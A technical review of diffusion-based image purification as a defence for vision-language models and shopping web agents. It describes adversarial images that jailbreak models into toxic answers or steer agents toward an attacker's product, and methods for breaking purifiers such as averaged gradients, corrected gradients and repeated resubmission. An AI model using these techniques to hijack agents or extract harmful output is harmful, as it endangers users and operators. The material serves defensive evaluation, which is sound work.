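Both diffusion methods still work against an attack of 16/255, where compression fails completely. They restore captions almost fully, probably because a caption needs only the main objects in the scene. They do worse on questions about text in images. On clean images with text, DiffCAP lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, about a quarter of the answers the model would otherwise have got right, and DiffPure lowered it by 16. Against a weaker attack of 2/255, JPEG-DL beat DiffPure on these questions, 27.2% to 22.0%.

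Lin and colleagues later reimplemented DiffCAP and ran it on two of the same image classification datasets. They measured 80.5% and 80.4% accuracy under attack, close to the published 80.9% and 81.1%, so the basic results are reproducible.

Part of DiffCAP's gain over DiffPure seems to come from using less noise, rather than from choosing a level for each image. DiffCAP usually stops well before $t = 0.075$, the fixed level in the DiffPure comparison. In a captioning test with a 2/255 attack, DiffCAP led by 11.2 points when DiffPure used that level, but by only 5.2 when DiffPure used a fixed 0.02. Choosing the level for each image helped more in a test with an adaptive attack at 8/255, where the fixed 0.02 was too weak and fell 18.2 points behind. On web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues found that estimating the level for each input gave no more robustness than one fixed level that reduced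 performance on clean inputs by the same amount.

For attacks stronger than 4/255, Fu and colleagues also had to supplement the stopping rule with a minimum level of 0.04, which applied regardless of the embeddings. In practice, an operator doesn't know the attack's strength in advance and would have to apply the minimum to every image or to none.

DiffCAP also worked when the attacker wanted a specific false description. Fu and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4-13B so that its description of a photo would match an unrelated caption, and scored how similar the two texts were. The average similarity was 0.42 with clean images, 0.73 under attack, and 0.47 after purification.

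There is much less evidence on jailbreaks. With a clean image, MiniGPT-4-13B gave a harmful answer to 16 of 40 harmful requests. An optimized image at 16/255 raised this to 24, and DiffCAP lowered it to 14. Purification roughly cancelled the attack's effect, but the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests. With only 40 requests, the true rate after purification could be from about 22% to 50%.

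### What DiffCAP's recovery theorem covers

Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the noisy image, before the denoiser runs. It treats the encoder as a classifier that picks the best-matching label from a list, and assumes that making an image fainter or stronger doesn't change the choice. Suppose that, with noise added to the clean image, the classifier picks the right label with a probability of at least $p_1$ and any other label with a probability of at most $p_2$. Then the right label will also be the most likely one for the attacked image, at every noise level from $t_{\min}$ up:

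$$t_{\min} = \frac{\sqrt{\beta_{\min}^2 + 2\Delta M} - \beta_{\min}}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min}$$

$$M = \log(1 + r^2), \qquad r = \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

$\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The reasoning is that two images become hard to tell apart once the added noise is large compared with the distance between them. The classifier must then treat them alike, so if it classifies the clean image correctly, it also classifies the attacked one correctly.

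For example, suppose every value in a 224 × 224 color image changes by 8/255, with $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$.

1. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. On the scale from −1 to 1, each changes by 16/255, or 0.063. The length of the perturbation is 0.063 × √150,528, about 24.3.
2. The two probabilities are 2.56 standard deviations apart. So $r$ is 2 × 24.3 / 2.56, or 19.0.
3. $M = \log(1 + 19.0^2) = 5.89$.
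4. With β from 0.1 to 20, $\Delta$ is 19.9 and $t_{\min} = (15.31 - 0.1) / 19.9 = 0.76$.

At that level the image keeps about 5% of its contrast, under noise equivalent to about 2,400 brightness levels. A denoiser could not recover the photograph from that and would produce a different picture. Scaling the pixels from 0 to 1 instead lowers the result only to 0.67. By comparison, Nie and colleagues used 0.15 for photographs of this kind, and DiffCAP usually stops below 0.075.

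The theorem also requires $\beta_{\min} \ge M$, which fails here because $\beta_{\min}$ is 0.1, far below the $M$ of 5.89. This particular problem can be fixed, because the proof uses the condition only to ensure $t_{\min} \le 1$. That holds as long as the average of $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$, here 10.05, is at least $M$.

The assumption about probabilities is a more serious problem. The theorem requires the classifier to recognize the clean image with the stated probability at every noise level up to $t = 1$. A probability of 0.9 is reasonable under light noise, but hardly when the noise is 19 times as strong as the image.

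The calculation can also be reversed to find the largest attack that the theorem covers at the noise level DiffCAP uses. At $t = 0.075$, with the same probabilities, the perturbation can have a length of at most 0.33. That is enough to change about 1,750 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level, or all of them by a tenth of a level. Attacks at 8/255 are about 75 times larger. Only the experiments support DiffCAP's good results against attacks of that size, so an operator shouldn't describe the method as provably secure.

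### Light purification leaves something like noise

Wang and colleagues measured how much of an attack remains after purification. They paired the toxic-text prompts from their noise tests with an image optimized to draw out more toxic answers. At 64/255, this image raised the rate of toxic answers in MiniGPT-4-13B from 34.8% to 67.2%. DiffPure at a light setting, $t = 0.05$, lowered it to 44.5%.

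The remaining ten points over the clean rate have little to do with the attack. Adding random noise to the clean image raised the rate to 44.1%, and purifying that noisy image left it at 44.3%. The attacks at 16/255 and 32/255 started from very different rates, but both ended up at about 45% after purification. Purification seems to have replaced the attack with ordinary noise, and MiniGPT-4 seems to be less safe with noisy images of any kind.

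To check this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the attacked one, before and after purification, and examined the distribution of the differences. The differences didn't follow the bell curve of random noise before purification, but they came close after purification at $t$ between 0.05 and 0.15. The test used kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, and was fairly lenient because it accepted values up to 6, while a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The distribution also doesn't show where in the picture the differences lie, so they could still form a pattern. Better evidence comes from the model's own vision encoder, where the purified image lay closer to a clean image with random noise than the attacked image did.

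If purification leaves only ordinary noise, a model that tolerates noise should then be safe. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the VLMs on about 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, adding random noise to 70% of the training images. They combined this training with DiffPure and called the result "DiffPure-VLM".

| MiniGPT-4-13B, toxic answers (%) | Clean | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
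|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no purification | 34.8 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Original model, $t = 0.05$ | – | 45.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Original model, $t = 0.1$ | – | 37.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no purification | 16.0 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuned model, $t = 0.05$ | – | 16.0 | 13.6 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, $t = 0.1$ | – | 15.8 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

At 32/255, fine-tuning alone left the rate at 53.7% and purification alone at 45.5%, but together they lowered it to 13.6%. Part of the drop came from the safety examples, which more than halved the rate on clean images. Purification needed more noise to counter the strongest attack. At 64/255, the light setting left the rate at 30.3%, while $t = 0.1$ left it at 10.6%. On the other two models, the combination brought the rate back to roughly that of the fine-tuned model on clean images. At 32/255 and $t = 0.05$, the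 rate fell from 70.6% to 33.4% for InternVL2-8B, compared with 29.9% on clean images, and from 62.5% to 43.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 43.6%.

The second gain requires retraining, so an operator can't get it by adding a defense around a finished model. The training takes only about three hours on one graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's weights. It also lowered scores on a general usefulness test by 3.7 points for InternVL2 and 2.7 points for LLaVA, though MiniGPT-4's score did not drop.

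These results also suggest that DiffCAP's jailbreak test could have missed a penalty from leftover noise. That test used the same model and type of attack, and purification appeared to bring the rate back to the clean level. But a ten-point penalty would amount to only four of the 40 requests, too few to notice.

An operator who can't retrain a model can still measure how far added noise raises its toxic rate. The increase varies a lot between models. With noise of 30 levels on a clean image, it was 1.0 point for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.6 points for InternVL2.5-8B. The test needs only harmless images, a noise generator and a set of difficult prompts, so the operator doesn't have to run an attack.

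## Testing image cleaning against an attacker who knows it

Most of the diffusion results so far come from tests against grey-box attackers. To test a purifier against an adaptive attacker, researchers need gradients that run from the model's output back through every cleaning step to the original pixels. These gradients are easy to get wrong, and when they are wrong, the attack fails and the purifier looks stronger than it is. This has happened repeatedly with published purifiers, mostly in tests on image classifiers, which take much less compute to attack than VLMs.

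### How broken gradients make a defense look strong

JPEG's rounding makes gradients useless to an attacker, an effect researchers call gradient masking. With a quantization step of 16, coefficients of 50, 51 and 52 all become 48, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A larger change still works, since 57 becomes 64. The image is therefore still vulnerable, but an attacker can't use the gradient to find such a change.

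*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three reasons a defense may not give an attacker useful gradients. Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work well for the next. Others use such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Diffusion purifiers are prone to at least the last two problems because they add fresh noise and run a network dozens of times.

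Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 machine learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of them. Seven relied on broken gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially. One of the seven was a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression and reducing the number of color levels. The strongest versions had a reported accuracy of over 60%, which the new attack reduced to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, was a forerunner of diffusion purifiers that cleaned images with an older kind of generative model. Against pixel changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

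### The two standard remedies

When a defense is random, the tester computes the gradient for many random draws at each step of the attack and follows the average, which points in a direction that works for a typical draw. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 20 draws, the random error in the gradient is about 22% of what it is with one. The paper introducing a defense that randomly resized and padded images called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy. Averaging reduced that accuracy to zero.

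When a step in the defense has no gradient, the tester uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The real defense still processes the image, but the gradient calculation replaces that step with a similar function that has a gradient. For JPEG compression, that function can return the image unchanged, because compression changes it very little.

That assumption is much less accurate for a diffusion purifier, which Liu and Wei found moves attacked images further from the originals. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, class BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers, but for several years it was the strongest test many of these purifiers faced.

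### How DiffPure fell from 74% to 47%

Computing gradients through a diffusion purifier takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

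In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a shorter purification as a stand-in for the full process. It removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they could compute gradients through it directly. They tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws per step.

| Defense | Earlier gradients | Robust accuracy, earlier (%) | Robust accuracy, direct gradients (%) |
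|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2 | 0.0 |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input image. ADP uses a related generative model, and DISCO uses a network that predicts clean color values.

A weak test can also make the worst version of a defense look like the best. Lee and Kim compared GDMP without steering and with two kinds of steering. Under BPDA, all three versions had between 74% and 76% accuracy. With direct gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with one kind of steering and only 6.9% with the other. That last version had the highest clean accuracy, 93.8%, so an operator relying on the BPDA results would probably have chosen it.

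Purification can weaken a model that is already robust. One classifier, trained on attacked images, had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, but 58.2% when a diffusion purifier processed the images first. Tests with the adjoint method had suggested the combination would help.

Lee and Kim recommend computing gradients directly through the whole defense. If there isn't enough memory, they prefer shortening the purification to using the adjoint method. They recommend attacking with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps while keeping it within the budget, and averaging the gradients over noise draws. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark of four attacks, was weaker against random defenses. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD.

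### Longer attacks, corrected gradients and repeated tries

*DiffAttack* (2023) added attack objectives at intermediate denoising steps to disrupt the purification. Its tests confirmed that purification works best with a moderate amount of noise. Purifiers that added little noise were vulnerable.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the full gradient and measured 45.8% accuracy under attack for DiffPure. Doubling the number of noise draws gave 45.6%, and doubling the number of attack steps gave 46.2%, so this particular attack had reached its limit. It required 400,000 runs of the denoising network for each image. The paper's own purifier, also called ADBM, uses a denoiser trained on attacked images. It kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same number of denoising steps, but the attacker still succeeded about half the time.

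An attack can reach its limit and still be weaker than another, for example because its gradients are wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the gradient code of earlier tests. In some tests, rounding differences made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels during the gradient computation. In others, the code left out the part of the gradient that runs through the steering. The second error invalidated the tests of MimicDiffusion, which generates a picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only for steering. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.7%. With corrected gradients, a majority vote over 128 purified copies was right for only 25.8% of the images, and all 128 copies were right for 2.7%.

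The number of tries matters because the purifier draws new noise each time. Suppose each purified copy of an attacked image leads to the right answer 85% of the time. A test with one copy will usually count that image as safe. But an attacker who submits it ten times has an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer. A majority vote over ten copies, by contrast, would be right about 99% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk from resubmission.

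The following results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 come from similar but not identical setups, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Test | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | One purified copy | 81.4 |
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint method | One copy | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | One copy | 51.1 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, full gradient | One copy | 45.8 |
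| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradient | Majority of 10 copies | 39.5 |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradient | All 10 copies | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Majority of 128 copies | 3.1 |

The low-frequency attack in the last row makes smooth changes that spread over neighboring pixels. It is limited by a threshold on a measure of visible difference, not by a fixed limit per pixel, so its result isn't directly comparable with those at 8/255. Its success isn't surprising, since added noise hides smooth changes less well than fine ones. Kassis and colleagues tested the attack on ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier, always with a majority vote, and the highest robust accuracy was 3.1%.

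Correct gradients seem to matter more to an attack's success than a clever objective. Once the gradients were corrected, the special techniques of DiffAttack and DiffHammer added little or nothing to a standard attack. In one test on larger photographs, DiffAttack was weaker than the standard attack, leaving robust accuracy 9.4 points higher.

These results also help settle whether purification removes the perturbation or just makes it hard to aim, a question from Liu and Wei's work. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that most of the protection comes from randomness, which hides the effective attack directions, and finds that purification does little to remove the perturbation itself. If so, attackers will take away more of the protection each time they get better at averaging over the noise.

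### How far to trust TARO's 90%

TARO, from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, doesn't run the usual denoising process from start to finish. It adjusts the image in several rounds. In each round, the denoiser estimates the clean image once from a heavily noised copy and once from a lightly noised copy. The first estimate, $u_c$, has less of the attack in it but also less detail, while the second, $u_f$, keeps more of both. TARO then moves the image toward

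$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

The target is the detailed estimate when γ = 1. The main setting uses γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the detail. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 87.0% with γ = 1.5 and 55.8% with γ = 3.

Under the low-frequency attack, Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0% for DiffPure and 90.1% for a hybrid version of TARO, which includes a second model trained on examples of attacks. Unlike DiffPure, the hybrid therefore depends on which attacks are chosen for training. Plain TARO kept 88.3% under PGD with approximate gradients, but only 71.1% under AutoAttack with full gradients. In the full-gradient test, Score-Opt, an older method of the same kind, kept 74.2%, and the hybrid kept 87.5%.

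The low-frequency test used 64 images in three trials. With that sample size, the true value behind the 90% result could be anywhere from about 81% to 96%. Chance can't explain the gap between 90% and 0%, so the small sample is not the main reason for doubt.

A bigger concern is that the attacks may have been too weak. Li, Sun and colleagues had measured 13.3% for Score-Opt with their own long attack, while Wesego and Rooshenas list 68.9% at the same budget and with the same type of classifier. The settings may differ, but a gap of more than 50 points suggests that some of the attacks in the TARO comparison are too weak for this family of purifiers. The PGD test also ran for only 20 steps, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim used, and neither it nor the AutoAttack test combined PGD with full gradients.

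Another reason for caution is that similar methods have done worse when retested. CLIPure, which also cleans an image by repeated adjustment, was reported to have 91.1% robust accuracy. Wesego and Rooshenas showed that the test code had treated each adjustment as fixed, although it depends on the attacker's input. When they corrected this, accuracy fell to 0%. They checked their own method, TARO, for a related error, and its robust accuracy fell by less than two points, which is encouraging. But outsiders have had only about seven months to attack TARO, and DiffPure's figure stood for about a year before Lee and Kim's tests. Until someone else has seriously tried to break TARO, its 90% is best read as a result against one attack, run by its creators.

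### Keeping the purifier secret

Keeping the choice of purifier secret helps against attackers who have only the unprotected model or can only send queries. Li, Sun and colleagues tried four such attacks on a house-number classifier, and accuracy with DiffPure averaged 92.2%, compared with 93.9% on clean images.

The protection is much weaker if the attacker develops the attack on a different purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues optimized attacks against one public diffusion purifier, then tried them unchanged on other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the target purifier. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation size of only 4/255. Switching at random between purifiers is unlikely to help much, since one perturbation can work against several of them.

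### What classifier results imply for VLMs

The weakness is in the purifier, so it doesn't disappear when a VLM replaces the classifier. Attackers can compute gradients through a VLM's vision encoder just as they can through a classifier. Larger images don't seem to help. On ImageNet photographs perturbed by up to 4/255, Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers kept 12% to 21% robust accuracy when all eight purified copies had to be classified correctly, and about 30% to 33% with a majority vote. A purifier that does well in grey-box tests on a VLM will probably do considerably worse against an attacker who has both the VLM's weights and the purifier.

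The percentages from these classifier tests don't carry over to VLMs, because the tests mostly count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attack on a VLM usually has to produce something more specific, such as a harmful answer or the choice of one product, which is harder. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues required a particular wrong label at 4/255, most of the attacks they compared almost never transferred. A seller who perturbs a product photo has the added difficulty of not knowing what the user will ask.

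How to count repeated attempts also depends on the attack. A user who wants a harmful answer can resubmit the same image until one purification fails, so the operator should measure the worst result across many purified copies. A seller gains each time an agent picks the product, so the average success rate is the better measure for that attack.

Adaptive tests on VLMs are scarce, though Lin and colleagues ran some on web-shop pages. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest putting ADBM in front of a VLM but did not test it there. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested VLMs but varied only the vision encoder, not a purifier.

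### How to judge a published purifier

An operator can check most of the following from the paper that introduces a purifier, and the rest by running its code.

1. Identify the strongest attack. If the attacker optimized only against the unprotected model, the result is a grey-box figure. If the strongest test of a diffusion purifier was BPDA, it says little about an adaptive attacker. PGD with averaging over noise draws is a reasonable minimum.
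2. Check that the gradients pass through the whole defense, including every denoising step, any steering and any repeated adjustment of the image. A shortened purification is an acceptable substitute if memory is the obstacle.
3. Look for the number of noise draws per attack step. Twenty is common, and doubling the number should leave robust accuracy about the same. The number of purified copies behind each verdict is a separate matter, and a single copy can hide a large risk from resubmission.
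4. See whether more attack steps still lower the accuracy. In the ADBM tests, going from 200 steps to 400 made no real difference. The 20-step adaptive test of F3, the directed-noise method, gives no such assurance.
5. Raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else, so accuracy that levels off above zero means that the attack isn't working properly.
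6. Compare the main attack with cruder ones. If random search, a single large step or an attack without gradients does better, the gradients are probably broken.
7. Find out who ran the tests, on how many images and with what kind of model. A result from outside researchers deserves more weight than one from the purifier's creators, and a purifier tested only on classifiers still needs an adaptive test with the operator's own VLM.

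## Setting up a purifier for screenshots and text-heavy images

Researchers tuned most diffusion purifiers on photographs of single objects, but a web page shown to an agent holds many small elements, and the right action may depend on one of them. Lin and colleagues measured how much this difference matters with AgenticPure, which tests purifiers placed in front of an agent that runs on Qwen3-VL-8B. Their results are a good guide to choosing settings, though most come from one model and a few hundred images.

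### The tasks, the attackers and the comparison

In one task, the model answers questions about writing in photographs from the TextVQA dataset. In the other, the shopping task, it picks the product named in a search box. The page is 960 × 540 pixels, and each of the five product photos is 176 pixels square. Lin and colleagues chose settings using 250 questions and 200 clean pages, and attacked 60 pages. They then repeated the main tests on up to 1,000 new questions and 300 new pages showing other kinds of products.

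The attacker can change a whole TextVQA photograph by up to 8/255, or one product photo on a web page by up to 64/255. Two people identified the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones. The grey-box attacker prepares eight perturbations for each page, five smooth and three built to survive web processing. Each defense is scored on the perturbation that does the most damage on that page. The adaptive attacker works on the exact page used in the test.

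Lin and colleagues compared defenses at settings that lower accuracy on clean images by about the same amount, which is why they tested JPEG at quality 60.

The main purifier is DC, from *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). It adds heavy noise ($t = 0.4$) where the model's attention is strongest and lighter noise ($t = 0.2$) elsewhere.

### Keep the full resolution

The diffusion model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, so DC normally shrinks its input to that size. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 20 pixels wide shrinks to 5. This shrinking lowered the score on the text questions by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0).

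The alternative to shrinking the image is to cut it at full size into overlapping 256 × 256 tiles, clean each one, and blend the overlaps. A web-shop page needs about 15 tiles. With tiles, DC lowered the score by only 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6). On the 1,000 new questions, shrinking lowered the score by 41.5 points and tiling by 5.9. On the web-shop pages, shrinking lowered it by 16.5 points and tiling by 3.0. Shrinking presumably did less harm there because a product photo stays recognizable at sizes where small print is unreadable.

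The 4-point figure doesn't apply to every model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking lowered the score on the text questions by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling did. Tiled DC therefore lowered it by about 26 points, far too much for a service that reads documents. Two purifiers that use less noise did better on the same model: SSNI lowered the score by about 2 points, and DiffCAP didn't lower it.

### Decide how to combine repeated draws

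Because the noise is random, each cleaned copy of an image is slightly different. Lin and colleagues scored four sets of cleaned copies separately and found that tiled DC lowered the score on the text questions by an average of 10.8 points, which is the loss to expect from cleaning each image once. The loss fell to 4.0 points when the model answered each question on 20 cleaned copies and the program took the most common answer. Voting can recover the correct reading because it recurs across copies, while misreadings tend to vary.

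Voting takes a lot of computation. One draw on a photograph took 1.41 seconds on a high-end H100 graphics processor, so 20 draws in sequence take about 28 seconds, plus the time for 20 VLM calls. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Voting also needs short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't suit long descriptions.

For the web shop, Lin and colleagues instead averaged the model's scores for the five product numbers over four cleaned copies and chose the number with the highest average. This needs only four draws, but the operator must have access to the model's token scores, which some hosted services don't provide.

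Adding more purified copies eventually stops helping. *DensePure* (2022) takes a majority vote over purified copies to obtain provable guarantees for image classifiers, and it gained almost nothing from using more than about 40 copies.

### Use few denoising steps

DC's original program runs the denoising network 200 times. Lin and colleagues used four larger steps instead and found almost no difference in quality. On the text questions, averaging four draws in both cases, scores fell by 11.4 points with 200 steps and 10.8 with four. On the web-shop pages, scores fell by 3.0 points with either version, and accuracy under grey-box attack was 88.3% with 200 steps and 87.5% with four. One draw on a page took 45.57 seconds with 200 steps and 1.05 seconds with four.

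The choice of sampler, the rule for moving from one noise level to the next, matters when there are so few steps. Li, Sun and colleagues compared two samplers for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Going from 100 steps to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 68.8% with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, but only from 93.5% to 92.4% with DDIM, which adds none. The four-step version of DC uses DDIM.

Seip and Hein dismissed diffusion purification for agents that operate a screen because it would delay each agent step too much. The 200-step version is too slow, taking about three minutes for four draws, but the short version takes about four seconds for the same number, which could be acceptable for many shopping tasks.

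Larger images take longer to purify. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that DiffPure takes about 12 minutes on a 1024 × 1024 image at a high noise level, while a one-step purifier takes half a second. The half-second figure measures only speed, because the researchers had not trained the one-step network at that size.

### Set one noise level for everything

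*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSNI, which, like DiffCAP, chooses a noise level for each image. A diffusion network computes a vector that points toward a more natural-looking version of the image. SSNI adds more noise when this vector is longer, because stronger perturbations gave longer vectors on CIFAR-10.

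This signal almost disappeared on the web-shop pages. Smooth perturbations of 64/255 raised SSNI's estimate for the attacked photo only from 0.0785 to 0.0793, probably because a smooth change looks like ordinary shading. Under grey-box attack, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed level of 0.175 with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. The gap was 18.3 points (8.3 to 30.0) on 60 pages and 17.9 points (12.8 to 23.4) on 273 new ones.

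DiffCAP, which stops adding noise once the image's embedding settles, kept 30.0%. Changing its encoder or threshold gave between 28.3% and 35.0%. A fixed noise level of 0.1 kept 51.7%, and both methods lost 1 point on clean images.

DC's attention mask didn't help either. Replacing the heavy noise inside the mask with the lighter level changed clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. Accuracy under attack fell by 3.3 points, but the interval, from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 9.2, includes zero. An operator can leave out the mask and adjust only one noise level.

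| Fixed noise level $t$ | Noise relative to image (brightness levels) | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under grey-box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 12 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.175 | 79 | 2.5 | 75.0 |
| 0.2 | 92 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 157 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 259 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

The noise column follows from the usual noise schedule. Accuracy under attack rises steeply until the noise is somewhat stronger than the 64-level perturbation. Above 0.2, more noise mainly damages clean pages.

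These comparisons concern visible perturbations. Against the fainter 8/255 attacks on photographs with text, SSNI kept 84.7%, close to four-step DC's 87.6%, while DiffCAP kept 60.6% and the unprotected model 22.8%. An operator who expects only faint perturbations has less reason to avoid SSNI, though it takes 12 seconds per draw on a web-shop page.

### Robustness on web-shop pages

On 43 of 60 pages, at least one of the eight grey-box perturbations made the undefended agent choose the attacker's card. The table gives accuracy under attack, with 95% intervals.

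| Defense | Clean cost (points) | Grey-box attacker (%) | Adaptive attacker (%) | Pages attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 60 |
| DC, four steps, stronger noise | 5.3 | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 60 |
| Fixed level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 60 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 60 |
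| Random noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 20 |

DC still had a grey-box advantage over JPEG on 273 new pages, where DC kept 83.2% (78.8 to 87.4) and JPEG kept 44.0% (38.1 to 49.8).

JPEG did much better against PRAC, Seip and Hein's attention attack. The difference comes from the attack, since JPEG and blur kept at least 95% against PRAC on Lin and colleagues' own pages. The standard version of PRAC is fainter and isn't built to survive compression. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) gives further evidence that simple transformations are unreliable. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the success rate of a different attack, at 16/255, only from 91.9% to 75.2%. Uniform noise of up to 16 levels lowered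 it to 45.7%, but the agents then completed only 58.5% of the tasks they could do without the defense.

The stronger setting of DC raises the noise outside the attention mask from 0.2 to 0.3. This lowered performance on clean images by another 2.3 points and raised it against the adaptive attacker by 23 points. The mask covers 15% of the page while the five photos fill about 30%, so at least half of the photo area gets the weaker noise in the standard setting.

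### Why the adaptive figures are upper bounds

Each accuracy figure under adaptive attack is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. This matters more for diffusion purifiers than for JPEG, where accuracy is already too low to fall much further. With a diffusion purifier, the attacker has to optimize through every tile that covers the photo, and may find a perturbation much weaker than the best one.

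The attack ran for 60 iterations. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed level fell from 95% to 80%, so 60 iterations were too few for the attack to reach full strength. DC fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but this check probably left out the most damaging perturbation, because 97.5% is far above the 57.5% in the main test.

On ten other pages, they raised the budget to 128/255, half the full pixel range. DC still chose correctly 30% of the time and the fixed level 35%. An attack with that large a budget should succeed more often, so gradient masking may be weakening it, or it may be too short. Neither check covered the stronger DC setting, so its 80.8% is the least tested of the high figures.

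The test was harsher than reality in one respect, because the attacker knew the exact page, including the four competing products, which a seller usually can't predict.

### One region decides, gets attacked and gets damaged

When Lin and colleagues blanked the photo of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21%, about the same as guessing among five cards. When they blanked another product's photo, accuracy was 93.5%. On photographs with text, a perturbation confined to the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while a perturbation of equal area outside the letters succeeded on 5% of 21 images. The attack on the letters had run longer, but it still succeeded on half the images when both attacks ran equally long.

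The accuracy loss from cleaning also comes mainly from the product photos. Cleaning only those photos lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page (1.05 times the loss, interval 0.95 to 1.16). Cleaning everything else lowered it by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

All three follow from the model's reliance on a small part of the image. The attacker changes those pixels because changes elsewhere barely affect the answer. A purifier's mistakes elsewhere do little harm for the same reason, so an operator can't preserve accuracy by leaving the background unpurified. But purifying only the photos that sellers upload could save time.

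Cleaning also leaves much of a smooth perturbation in place. After DC, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained on the photo, although the agent usually chose correctly. This agrees with evidence from classifiers that purification removes little of a perturbation.

### An order of work

1. Collect clean inputs as for the simpler transformations, but more of them. With 200 pages, the interval for DC's 3-point cost ran from −0.3 to 6.5, so a limit of a few points needs closer to 1,000.
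2. Run the purifier on full-resolution tiles with four DDIM steps.
3. Decide how many draws the service can afford and how to combine them. Measure clean cost with exactly that procedure.
4. Raise one fixed noise level until the clean cost reaches the limit.
5. Attack the result with visible perturbations built to survive web processing, and compare it with JPEG at the same clean cost.
6. Attack through the purifier itself, with the same checks as for a published purifier.

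| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes objects but misreads small print | Something shrinks the image before or during cleaning | Use tiles, and check the upload path |
| The same image gets different answers on repeat runs | The answer depends on a single draw | Combine several draws |
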